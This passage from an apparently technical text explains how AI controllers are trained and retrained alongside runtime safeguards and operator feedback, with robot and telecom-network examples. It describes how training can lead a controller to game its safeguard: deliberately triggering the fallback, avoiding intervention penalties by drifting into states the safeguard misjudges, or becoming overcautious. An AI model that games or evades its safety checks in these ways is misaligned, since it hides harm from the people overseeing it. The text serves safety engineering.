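The reason for an intervention matters because some interventions have nothing to do with the quality of the action. The monitor on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum also stepped in when the neural network's output arrived late. Penalizing the proposed action in that case would wrongly teach the AI that the action itself was bad. Engineers also need records of the actions that the gate allowed, because records of interventions don't include any harm those actions caused.

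### Crediting the wrong action

The recorded outcome resulted from the fallback's action. Suppose the training software instead pairs that outcome with the AI's proposal.

| Proposal at 0.6 | Next deviation without the safeguard | Next deviation in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| +0.1 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

If the AI gets more reward for a smaller deviation, the dangerous push now looks better than the correct one. The AI learns to push the load up to make the fallback pull it down.

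Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the safeguard will stay on with the same fallback. Proposing +0.1 does lead to 0.57 under those conditions, but may not once someone switches the safeguard off or changes the fallback. To learn how the equipment itself behaves, the AI needs training data that pairs the executed action with 0.57, or its own proposal with the predicted 0.82, marked as a prediction.

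### Penalizing interventions

The simplest use of the record is a penalty λ in the reward. If the original reward is *r*, the AI receives

*r*′ = *r* − λ

whenever the safeguard intervened, and *r* otherwise.

A small λ may not change anything. Suppose the reward in the load example is the negative of the next deviation, so triggering the fallback gives a reward of −0.57 and the correct action gives −0.62. Counting only that step, the AI still gets more reward by triggering the fallback if λ is below 0.05. The real threshold is higher because the fallback also improves the steps that follow.

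A large λ can make the AI too cautious. Suppose a type of harmless action earns 1 more than a cautious alternative, but the gate wrongly blocks it in a fraction *p* of cases, and the AI cannot predict which ones. A blocked action earns nothing extra. The average gain is then (1 − *p*) − *p*λ, which is negative when λ exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Share of these actions blocked | λ above which the AI should avoid them |
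|---|---|
| 2% | 49 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

A gate with fixed rules repeats its mistakes, so its false blocks probably cluster in a few kinds of action. A false-block rate of 2% overall could be 50% for one kind of reroute, and a λ of 2 would then be enough to make the AI stop choosing that reroute. Engineers can reduce this effect by removing the penalty from blocks that turn out to be false.

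Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, describe the same trade-off in robots. They find penalties for safety violations hard to tune and say that training tends to produce an overly conservative or overly aggressive strategy. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an overcautious safeguard is particularly harmful in the states where the task reward is highest, and therefore gives those states extra weight when training the safeguard.

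### Training on the corrected action

Engineers can also replace the AI's proposal in the training data with the action that the safeguard executed. This credits the outcome to the action that produced it, but the data then contain only acceptable actions, so the AI can't learn from them that its own proposal was bad.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared these methods by training 880 controllers on a simulated pendulum and two versions of a spacecraft docking task. They tested every controller with the safeguard on and off. The table gives averages for one algorithm and one safeguard in the simpler docking task, where the safeguard enforces speed limits.

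| Training method | Docked, safeguard on | Docked, safeguard off | Steps with an intervention, safeguard on | Steps over a limit, safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Safeguard and penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Safeguard and corrected action | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |
| No safeguard, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |

When trained without a penalty for interventions, the controller broke a speed limit on about two-thirds of its steps with the safeguard off. It still docked almost as often as with the safeguard on, so the success rate alone could not show whether it had learned to fly safely. A small penalty nearly eliminated the speeding. The penalty was 0.001 for each step with an intervention, though larger for speeding, compared with a reward of 1 for docking.

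Training on corrected actions failed completely here. The safeguard intervened on almost every step, and when it was turned off, runs ended after an average of 18 steps. The method did work on the pendulum with a different learning algorithm, which needed almost no interventions afterwards. The result therefore depends heavily on the algorithm.

### Neural Simplex

The original Simplex architecture left the fallback in control until someone re-enabled the main controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added retraining and an automatic return of control. The method has four steps.

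1. The fallback takes over as in ordinary Simplex, and the rejected action goes into the training data with a large penalty.
2. While the fallback runs the equipment, the neural controller keeps proposing actions. A simulator predicts one step ahead for each proposal and calculates the reward it would have earned.
3. The training software updates the neural controller at every step that the fallback is in control. It uses the controller's own proposals and never the fallback's actions.
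4. The neural controller takes over again when the system is far enough from the switching limit, or when a simulation of the next ten steps shows no need for another switch.

The safeguard continues to check every action after the return, so safety does not depend on whether the retraining worked.

Phan and colleagues first compared penalties with corrected actions on a pendulum. The controller trained on corrected actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average, while the one trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without proposing one. The result was the same with both learning algorithms they tried.

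They then tested the full method on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates. To measure the effect, they ran each version of the controller alone from the same 1,000 starting positions and stopped a run when the safeguard would have stepped in.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
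|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard needed | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Target reached | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

After 50,000 updates, 57 fewer runs needed the safeguard, but only 42 more reached the target. The other 15 ran out of time, so the rover may have become too cautious for a while. By the end, fewer runs needed the safeguard and fewer ran out of time. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped much less, and 78 runs still needed the safeguard. Phan and colleagues think their retraining worked better because it concentrated on states near the switching limit.

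In a simulated artificial pancreas, the fallback switched off the pump when the neural controller was about to give too much insulin. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. On the pendulum, it took over 27 times in the first 1,000 runs and once in the next 1,000.

These results probably overstate the method's benefits. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the pancreas and pendulum controllers, which left much room for improvement, and the rover met the same obstacles in training and testing. The controlled systems were also simulated, as were the predictions used for retraining. The model of Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot left out wheel slip and motor delays, and a controller retrained on predictions from such a model would learn the model's errors too.

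### Keeping the safeguard on throughout training

In several papers from 2025 and 2026, the safeguard is active from the start of training and is treated as part of the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not reduce performance in the long run. Its ideal safeguard changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can be kept safe. The safeguard therefore never changes the actions of a safe policy, and the best policy with the safeguard active performs as well as the best safe policy.

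The proof requires the same safeguard during training and operation, a safe starting state, and equipment whose behaviour does not change over time. A safeguard with false blocks does not meet the definition, so the proof does not remove the concern about timidity. It also does not show how long training will take.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car. One safeguard simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and it allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Another relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred under two standard methods with no safeguard. Rewards at the end of training matched or exceeded those of the standard methods.

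Wu and colleagues extended the proof to two-player games and trained robot dogs to race past each other to a touchdown line. The robots had a safeguard that stayed on instead of a safety penalty. In simulation, they won more often than robots trained with eight other methods.

*FAITH* (2026) also leaves safety out of the task reward, but trains the safeguard alongside the controller. It keeps old data on unsafe and borderline states, because a network can lose what it learned about states that no longer appear in its training data. Likewise, if engineers delete records of blocked actions once the AI stops attempting them, later retraining may bring those mistakes back.

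### Reliance on the safeguard

An AI trained behind a safeguard may be unsafe without it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured this in *CBF-RL*, using a simulated navigation task with 1,000 random obstacle layouts. They used a barrier-function filter as the safeguard and a penalty that grew with the size of the filter's correction.

| Training method | Success with the safeguard | Success without it |
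|---|---|---|
| No safeguard or penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Safeguard only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Safeguard and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A controller trained with only the safeguard performed worse without it than a controller trained with no protection. Adding the penalty removed most of this reliance on the safeguard. Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot trained with both the safeguard and the penalty can run without the safeguard, and their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. In the navigation task, however, removing the safeguard raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, which is a good reason to keep it where possible.

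A penalty does not always prevent a controller from relying on the safeguard. When Hamilton and colleagues used a different safeguard in the simpler docking task, their penalized controllers succeeded in 73% of runs with it and 46% without it. Reliance varied with the random seed used in training, so engineers have to test each trained controller. The study did not examine how the size of the penalty affects reliance.

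Reliance on the safeguard can also improve performance. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the controller chose both its control actions and how long to wait between them, and training with a safeguard let it wait longer. A reward for stability could not produce the same result without the safeguard.

Even if the safeguard always stays on, the AI's reliance on it removes a layer of protection. Suppose the safeguard misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and its errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI proposes a dangerous action in one of every 1,000 decisions, one gets through about every million decisions. If the AI proposes a dangerous action in two of every three decisions, one gets through about every 1,500 decisions.

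### When interventions become rarer

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the safeguard corrected a drifting car heavily at first and much less later in training. Runs also lasted longer, so the controller had probably improved. A fall in interventions is harder to interpret without such evidence.

Suppose a cooling plant's safeguard has thermometers in only one of two rows of servers. It blocks any action that would overheat the first row, and the AI receives a penalty for each block. The AI can avoid the penalty by sending more cold air to the first row and less to the second. The interventions then stop, but the second row overheats. This can happen even if the AI has no information about the missing thermometers, because training favours any behaviour that avoids the penalty.

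Engineers can distinguish the possible explanations by measuring performance and harm separately from interventions.

| Why interventions fell | Task performance | Harm, measured with sensors the safeguard does not use |
|---|---|---|
| The policy improved | Steady or better | Steady or lower |
| The policy became timid | Worse | Steady or lower |
| The policy moved into states the safeguard misjudges | Often steady or better | Higher |

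To test whether the controller relies on the safeguard, engineers also have to run it in a simulator with the safeguard off. They should start the old and new versions from the same states, because a week with few disturbances on the real equipment can reduce interventions without any change in the policy. Phan and colleagues did this for the rover and also counted the runs that ran out of time, which would reveal a policy too cautious to finish. But they judged safety by the same rule that triggered the fallback, so their test could not detect states that the rule misjudged.

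## Retraining the AI from operator decisions

Operators can notice harm that the safeguard's rules miss. In the cooling plant with thermometers in only one row of servers, the safeguard's records would show no problem even while a technician in the second row could feel that it was too hot. Operators' decisions are therefore a second source of training data, though they have weaknesses of their own.

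### What an operator can supply

| Operator's response | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The action looked acceptable | Whether the operator read the case |
| Rejection | The action looked wrong | Which action would be right |
| Better action | What this operator would do in this state | Whether other operators would agree |
| Takeover | The situation had become unacceptable | Which earlier action led to it |
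| Reason | The fact that decided the matter | Whether the fact is true |
| Implicit signal, such as ignoring advice | The advice may have been useless | Why the operator ignored it |

In the load example, an operator who rejects +0.1 at a deviation of 0.6 rules out only that value. If the operator also explains that the load would pass 0.75, that rules out every value above +0.03, about a third of the AI's range. If the operator suggests a better action, such as −0.1, the AI has one value to copy.

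Implicit signals take none of the operator's time, but they are hard to interpret. An operator who ignores a recommendation may disagree with it, may have already fixed the fault, or may be busy with something else.

### From the control room to a training example

In the earlier example of the weak channel, the AI controller proposes adding 3 dB at an amplifier. If the channel carries a hospital's traffic, the gate sends the proposal to the operator. The operator might reject it, name the channel's own transmitter as the cause, and move the traffic to a spare.

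In Ciena's design, the safeguard passes the operator's input to the learning algorithms. Ong and colleagues don't specify what a training example looks like, but they describe feedback in more detail for their fault-prediction program, which keeps an "issue file" of probable causes and recommended repairs for each known problem. Operators give explicit feedback by selecting a cause, correcting it, adding a new one or editing the repair steps.

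The program also collects implicit feedback from ordinary work. When an operator starts a recommended repair, the program uses that decision to estimate how accurate its recommendations are. It also learns from moves into and out of quarantine, a holding area for equipment that behaves abnormally for unknown reasons.

For the weak channel, a good record would extend the intervention record with the operator's part.

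| Field | Weak channel |
|---|---|
| State on the operator's screen | One weak channel, all others normal |
| Proposal and answer | Add 3 dB, rejected |
| Explicit feedback | Cause: failing transmitter. Better action: use the spare |
| Implicit feedback | The operator skipped the recommended steps and answered after 90 seconds |
| Outcome | The hospital's signal is normal, and the other channels are unchanged |
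| Later confirmation | A technician tests the old transmitter and finds it faulty |

This case supplies two training examples. The model that diagnoses faults gets the telemetry paired with "failing transmitter". The model that chooses actions gets the same state, with the move to the spare marked as good and the extra 3 dB marked as rejected.

The confirmation is worth waiting for because a good outcome doesn't prove the operator's diagnosis. The spare would have restored the signal even if the real fault had been a dirty connector beside the old transmitter.

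Predictions are even harder to label. If the program predicts a loss of signal within four days and the operator cleans the connector, the signal continues whether or not the prediction was right, so someone has to record whether the connector was dirty.

Ong and colleagues also want the program to run repairs without a person once its measured accuracy and false positive rate are good enough. If a repair counts as accurate whenever an operator approves it, accuracy measures only operators' agreement, and an operator who approves every repair will soon qualify a bad one for automation. Fifty correct repairs in a row wouldn't show that a repair is reliable either, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

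### Retraining the AI or loosening the safeguard

When an operator releases an action that the gate held, engineers can use that decision to train the AI controller, treating the action as a good example, or to change the gate so that it no longer holds such actions. Ong and colleagues expect human feedback to reduce the safeguard's false positives.

Changing the gate is riskier. Suppose the safeguard in the load example takes over whenever the deviation exceeds 0.54, and operators mark 19 of every 20 takeovers as unnecessary because the AI was about to correct the load anyway. Software that learns from these marks might raise the trigger to 0.6, where one worst-case push would put the load beyond recovery. The operators were right about those 19 takeovers, but the lower trigger is still needed for the one in which the AI was not about to correct the load. It would be better for the gate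 to check the proposed action as well as the state.

The feedback is also lopsided, because operators notice false blocks and seldom notice harm that the gate let through. In the earlier alarm example, the check produces about 200 false blocks a day and misses one harmful action. If each error counted equally, feedback for loosening the check would outnumber feedback for tightening it by about 200 to 1, even if somebody reported every miss. The Canadian telecom company Rogers had a similar problem before its 2022 outage, when an algorithm lowered the risk rating of an upgrade because the earlier phases had gone well.

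Engineers can reasonably let feedback adjust settings that began as estimates, such as a confidence threshold or the weights in a risk score. Limits calculated from the fallback's ability to recover should change only when someone repeats the calculation. For everything else, a sensible default is to let feedback tighten the safeguard automatically but require an engineer's approval to loosen it.

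### Labels from the states the AI reaches

The simplest way to use operators' actions is to copy them. Engineers record what operators did in many states and train the AI to predict the same action. But competent operators rarely get into bad states, so the records contain few examples of getting out of them. After its first mistake, the AI may be in a state unlike anything in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

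Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step in familiar states, and let *T* be the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, one mistake makes every later step wrong too. A mistake at the first step spoils all *T* steps and a mistake at the last step spoils one, so the average number of wrong steps is roughly ε*T*²/2. If ε is one in 1,000, a 10-step task has about 0.055 wrong steps on average and a 100-step task has about 4.9, or about 90 times as many.

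Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Its basic loop is:

1. The expert performs the task, and the software trains a first policy on the record.
2. The current policy runs, and the software records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
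4. The software adds the new labels to all the earlier ones, retrains the policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

At the end, engineers keep the version that does best in validation. The expert can also control some steps in early rounds, but Ross and colleagues found that leaving this out often worked best.

The policy now has labels for the states that its own mistakes lead to. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles every step after it. After enough rounds, the policy's extra cost over the expert's is at most *uT*ε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches. If a mistake adds at most the cost of two steps (*u* = 2) and ε is again one in 1,000, the first term is 0.02 for 10 steps and 0.2 for 100. The extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task because a policy that can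 recover from a mistake doesn't keep adding cost for it until the task ends.

This depends on the expert being able to recover. In the load example, even a perfect operator limited to the AI's pushes could not bring the load back once it passed 0.5. There, *u* grows with *T* and the advantage over plain copying disappears. Labels collected just below 0.5 would be much more useful than those collected above it.

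### Letting the operator choose when to take over

DAgger is hard for people to use when the system moves fast. In its simplest form, the expert has to name the right action while the learner is in control, so an expert labeling a car's steering turns a wheel that has no effect on the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this lack of feedback makes people's labels worse. In their human-gated (HG) version, the policy drives until the expert decides to take over. The expert then has full control until the car is safe again, and only the expert's actions during these recoveries become new labels.

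Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each method started with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving and gained up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In a short test, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the policy trained by plain copying had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues say there was too little data for firm conclusions.

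The software also used the takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's "doubt". The policy was a group of neural networks, and its doubt was the amount by which their outputs differed. The threshold was the average of the last quarter of the doubt values recorded at takeovers. In simulation, runs that started with doubt below the threshold had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre as runs that started above it. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a later system could switch to a more conservative controller when doubt exceeds the threshold. The threshold would then work like a Simplex trigger, but without a proof that the fallback controller can recover.

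Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that HG-DAgger needs a person who can spot danger and react quickly. It therefore can't be used on the microgrid described earlier, where the safeguard switched about nine milliseconds before a violation.

In other methods, the software determines when to involve a person. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes one that brings in human help based on the policy's uncertainty. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's action with the policy's instead of switching fully between them. Blending suits a robot arm, but it would make little sense when the operator and the AI have chosen different routes for a channel.

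### Treating the takeover as a penalty

An AI trained to copy an operator's corrections becomes about as good as those corrections, and people often find it easier to recognize a mistake than to correct it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Hard braking is a poor action to copy, because the car should have avoided the situation.

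RLIF uses the operator's decision to take over as the reward. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0. Reinforcement learning then favours behaviour that avoids takeovers, which can include acting differently several steps earlier. This resembles the penalty for safeguard interventions, except that a person triggers it and there is no other reward.

In simulation, Luo, Dong and colleagues used artificial experts of varying skill. One task was to turn a pen in a robotic hand.

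| Training method | Score with an expert at about 90% | Score with an expert at about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF, takeovers when the policy does badly | 88 | 64 |
| RLIF, takeovers at random | 43 | 28 |
| HG-DAgger | 73 | 29 |

The policy became far better than the weak expert when takeovers were well timed, but most of the benefit disappeared when they were random. The simulated experts judged the policy's actions with a separate measure of quality, so an expert could be bad at the task and still good at spotting mistakes. In two robot experiments where real people took over, the robot learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time after 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth in 95% of attempts.

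A network operator couldn't safely use RLIF's reward alone. If operators step in only when the AI does something harmful, an AI that never proposes anything earns the maximum reward of 0. Engineers would have to keep the ordinary reward for serving traffic, or operators would also have to step in when the AI fails to act.

### Results on robots

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a method that combines corrections with a reward for finishing the task. A person first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, and the person takes over briefly to correct it when it gets stuck. The software stores these corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. It draws equally from the two collections in training, so corrections get more weight than ordinary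 practice.

| Task | Training time | Success, copying people | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Average of all tasks | | 49.7% | 100% |

The robots also worked 1.8 times as fast on average as those trained by copying. Both methods had the same amount of human data, but HIL-SERL also learned from the robot's own attempts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections. Robots that scored 100% may still fail sometimes. For a complete furniture assembly, the score means ten successes in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

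Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over from the robot for long periods and finishing its task. This leads the software to overestimate how good the robot's situation was, and can make training unstable. An operator who fixes every network fault from start to finish would produce the same kind of data.

Later systems use corrections to train large general-purpose models that take images and spoken or written instructions as input. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained one such model on demonstrations, its own attempts and experts' corrections. A second model estimates how far each situation is from success. The training software uses these estimates to mark each action as better or worse than expected, and the robot model learns from both kinds. At run time, it is told to produce the better kind. On some of the hardest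 tasks, the method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and others assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

*Learning While Deploying* (2026) pooled attempts and corrections from 16 two-armed robots. A single model averaged a 95% success rate on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs that took three to five minutes. In *SOP* (2026), a fleet similarly sends its experience and corrections to a central learner. Human corrections may not always be necessary. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) improves a trained policy across 96 robots using only the outcomes of their attempts.

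### From robots to networks and plants

These results show that corrections can improve a controller quickly when attempts are short, failures do little harm and success is easy to see. A robot that takes five to ten seconds per attempt can make several hundred attempts in an hour or two. A network that has a particular fault twice a month would take about 20 years to produce 500 examples, and operators would not cause the fault deliberately to collect them faster, because doing so could cut off a hospital's connection.

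A digital twin can supply more attempts, but the AI then also learns the twin's errors. Common faults are more promising for retraining. Ong and colleagues say that most network problems repeat, so a large operator may collect enough examples of dirty connectors, even if it never collects enough examples of double cable cuts.

Operators' decisions are also less consistent than those of a single robot trainer. Suppose half of them respond to a weak channel by adding 2 dB and the other half leave the amplifier alone and send a technician. An AI that learns the average adds 1 dB, which no operator recommended and which may not fix the channel or prompt a visit. The training data should record the two answers separately, with the reasons for each. The reasons may resolve the disagreement, for example by showing that one group knew about a spare technician nearby.

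The robot experiments suggest that, for networks too, short, specific corrections made when a mistake happens are more useful than a large archive of routine approvals, provided the software also records what happened afterwards.

### Missing, careless and false labels

Operators usually label only what the gate flags. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 reroutes in a week, the gate flags 50, and the operators find 20 of those harmful. In the labeled data, 40% of reroutes are harmful, so the AI may learn to avoid reroutes altogether. The data also contain no example of a harmful reroute that the gate missed.

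Random audits can correct both errors. If operators check a random 95 of the 950 unflagged reroutes and find two harmful ones, the best estimate is 20 harmful reroutes among the 950. The total is then about 40 in 1,000, or 4%, and the gate catches only half of them. In training, each audited case should count ten times, because it stands for ten reroutes. The estimate is rough, since finding two is compatible with anything from about 2 to 70 missed cases, but it is much better than assuming none were missed.

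Rejected actions leave a related gap in the training data, because nobody sees what they would have done. Engineers can test them on a digital twin, or let through a small random share of those that are easy to reverse and affect no important service.

A tired operator who approves everything creates labels that look the same as careful ones. If operators wrongly approve one in five harmful actions, the AI learns from those cases that the harm is acceptable. With a second reviewer who makes mistakes at the same rate, but independently, only one in 25 harmful actions would pass both reviews. The second reviewer must not see the first answer, and should preferably work later, without a deadline. Reviewing every case twice would double the work, so engineers can reserve second reviews for cases that will enter the training data. They should also exclude from that data approvals given within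 a second or two, and any action that ran only because the time for a veto expired.

An attacker with a stolen operator account can also add false labels deliberately. Thirteen false approvals would outnumber 12 genuine labels for a rare fault but would hardly matter among 10,000 labels for a common one. Each label therefore needs a record of who gave it, when, from which device, and which version of the AI made the proposal. Engineers can limit how many labels any one account contributes to a rare class and have someone review sudden changes.

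Checks on the operator's account don't help if the attacker has falsified the telemetry, because an honest operator may then give a wrong answer. The record should also include what the independent view showed at the time, so that engineers who later discover that a sensor gave false readings can find every label that relied on it. Ong and colleagues allow AI systems in different parts of a network to exchange models, which could spread the effect of bad labels from one part to others.

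### Releasing the retrained model

Retraining can fix one mistake and introduce another, so engineers need to test a retrained model as they would a new controller. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends first searching for wrong decisions and for decisions whose explanation conflicts with human perception. Engineers then retrain the model on these failures and start formal verification only when the search finds no more. The paper warns that such testing can improve a model without proving it safe.

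Replaying past cases is a good first test of a retrained model. These cases should include every harmful proposal that operators have rejected, so that engineers notice if the model repeats an old mistake. But a past case shows only the outcome of the action that someone carried out. If the new model proposes a different action, engineers have to simulate the result or ask an operator to judge it.

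Next, the new model can run on live telemetry while the old controller stays in charge. The gate checks the new model's proposals and then discards them. This test reveals wrong responses to current conditions, but it cannot show where the new model's own mistakes would lead, because the network stays in states that the old controller produces. DAgger addresses this weakness.

Only a limited deployment can show that. The new model might control one region, or only services that customers can do without for a while. Ong and colleagues include a way to confine the AI's actions so that they affect other services less. If the model takes 1,000 actions a day in the region, about a month without a harmful action would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 is harmful. The model has to stay the same throughout that month. A month without cable cuts also provides no evidence about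 how the model handles them.

Ciena's design can quarantine a model that causes trouble and return to an earlier, stable one. It can also switch the AI to a more cautious reward. For the return to work, engineers have to keep the old model's weights and the software that prepares its inputs, and check that the model still suits the current network. They also need to find and remove the labels that caused the problem. Otherwise, the next round of training will probably produce the same fault.

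### Retraining one part at a time

Engineers should not retrain the AI and the safeguard on the same data at the same time. Suppose the records wrongly show two links to a hospital in separate ducts, and operators approve 30 plans that use one link as a backup for the other. The AI learns to propose such plans. If the safeguard learns from the same approvals, it stops flagging those plans, so one error in the records causes both to fail.

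Changing the AI and the gate at the same time also makes the results hard to interpret. If the number of flagged actions falls from 209 a day to 100, the AI may have improved or the gate may have become more lenient. If the gate hasn't changed, engineers can at least rule out the second explanation.

When the safeguard needs an update, a different team can prepare it from separate evidence, such as equipment tests and confirmed incidents, and test it on a fixed set of harmful commands. If the AI and the safeguard must both change in the same month, engineers can replay the same cases through all four combinations of old and new AI with old and new safeguard. If a harmful action passes only with the new safeguard, whichever AI is running, the new safeguard is probably the cause.

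## Several AI controllers acting on one system

A mobile network can run several AI controllers at once, often from different companies. Each may have a sensible goal and a gate that checks its actions, but two actions that are acceptable on their own can still do harm together.

Suppose three neighbouring radio cells have equal capacity, and engineers want each cell to stay at or below 80% load. Cell A is at 10%, B at 50% and C at 85%. An energy-saving controller proposes switching A off and moving its users to B, which would rise to 60%. At about the same time, a traffic-steering controller proposes moving 30 percentage points of load from C to A, which would leave A at 40% and C at 55%.

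A gate that checks each action separately approves both actions, because neither would overload a cell by itself. Together, they send C's users to A, which is shutting down. If all of A's users then move to B, B's load rises to 90%, and any who don't move lose their connections.

Checking the latest telemetry helps only if the first action has already taken effect. If the gate approves the switch-off and checks the other proposal a moment later, the telemetry still shows A as a working, nearly empty cell. The gate has to record what it has approved and include the expected effects in its next check.

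Looking only for controllers that change the same setting would also miss this conflict, because one controller turns cells on and off and the other changes which cell serves each user.

### Announcing a change to the other controller

*Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing by O-RAN RIC* (Akman, Oliver and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to coordinate an energy-saving controller with a traffic-steering controller. In one, the energy-saving controller sends a policy that forbids the steering controller from using a certain cell. The steering controller moves the users elsewhere, and the energy-saving controller waits until the cell has no connections before switching it off. In a test, this moved ten users from one cell to another that already had two.

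The other way is for the cell's own status to signal that it is about to enter energy-saving mode, so that the steering controller moves its traffic to other cells. This works better when the two controllers come from different companies, because the energy-saving controller can be designed without reference to the steering controller.

In the three-cell example, an announcement would let the steering controller choose B instead of A. With A off, B is at 60% and can take 20 points from C. Both controllers then mostly meet their objectives.

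The demonstration cut the energy use of the extra-capacity cells by about 25%, with 99.999% accessibility. It ran on an emulated network based on Vodafone data, and most of the researchers worked for companies whose products were in the test. The researchers don't report a comparison run without announcements, so the result doesn't show how much harm the coordination prevented.

### A wider view

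Announcements work only between controllers that engineers have designed to send and use them, but a shared safeguard can check controllers that have no information about each other. Ong and colleagues describe a safeguard that supervises several AI systems, possibly in different technical layers or run by different operators. They warn that even copies of one trained model can learn to behave differently in different parts of a network.

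For the three cells, a shared safeguard would add each approved action to a forecast of the network's state and check the next proposal against that forecast. This avoids the conflict in either order, but it saves energy only if the safeguard approves the switch-off first. In that case, the safeguard has to block the move to A, but the steering controller can try B instead. If the safeguard approves the steering action first, A's forecast load is 40%, and the safeguard has to block the switch-off.

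An action may affect more networks than any single safeguard can see. In Ciena's design, a safeguard can therefore communicate with one in a neighbouring network to check whether an action would cause problems there. Suppose an AI in network P proposes sending 30 units of traffic through network Q, which has room for 20. Q's safeguard could reply with the limit of 20 without revealing other details about its network.

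Q's safeguard would also have to reserve that capacity. Otherwise, it could offer the same 20 units to both P and another neighbour, and Q could receive 40. The reservation should expire if P doesn't use it. If P's safeguard gets no answer, it should treat Q as having no room.

### Choosing which controller acts

An arbiter decides which of several competing actions run, and when. The simplest arbiter gives each controller a fixed priority, but this can block a controller unnecessarily.

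Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, propose using priorities only when the controllers' goals cannot both be met. Their controllers act only when a measurement leaves an acceptable range. If two controllers have targets *r*₁ and *r*₂ with tolerances δ₁ and δ₂, their ranges overlap when

|*r*₁ − *r*₂| ≤ δ₁ + δ₂

For example, if two controllers have targets of 23 and 33 megabits per second and each has a tolerance of 10, both accept anything from 23 to 33, so the arbiter lets them share control. With more than two controllers, checking every pair is enough.

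Zolghadr and colleagues simulated an energy-saving controller and a throughput controller on one cell. Each accepted throughput within 10 of its target. When the targets were up to 17 apart, throughput fell outside the accepted ranges by less than 0.2% on average. When they were 18 to 20 apart, the ranges still overlapped, but the average rose to about 5.8%. The cell could use only six sizes of radio allocation, and none of them produced a throughput inside the narrow overlap. Controllers with overlapping ranges may therefore be impossible to satisfy together with the available settings.

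The test also compares only measurements that both controllers monitor. If an energy-saving controller monitors power use and a steering controller monitors load, they share no measurements, so they pass automatically. The test could therefore miss the conflict over cell A.

Engineers can also look for conflicts before deployment. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) discusses testing each application alone in a sandbox to learn how it makes decisions. But the harm from a conflict between two applications can vary greatly with operating conditions. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) contrasts pre-deployment methods with methods that intercept control messages while the network is running.

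### Decisions that carry their assumptions

The idea of storing each decision's assumptions, which Belter and Głąbowski suggest for approvals that go out of date, also applies to conflicts between controllers. In their research proposal from September 2026, which they have not yet tested, a decision *d* consists of an action *a* and the assumptions α and dependencies δ on which it rests:

*d* = (*a*, α, δ)

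The decision remains valid while the network's state satisfies α and the dependencies in δ stay within acceptable limits. When one of them changes, the safeguard checks the decision again.

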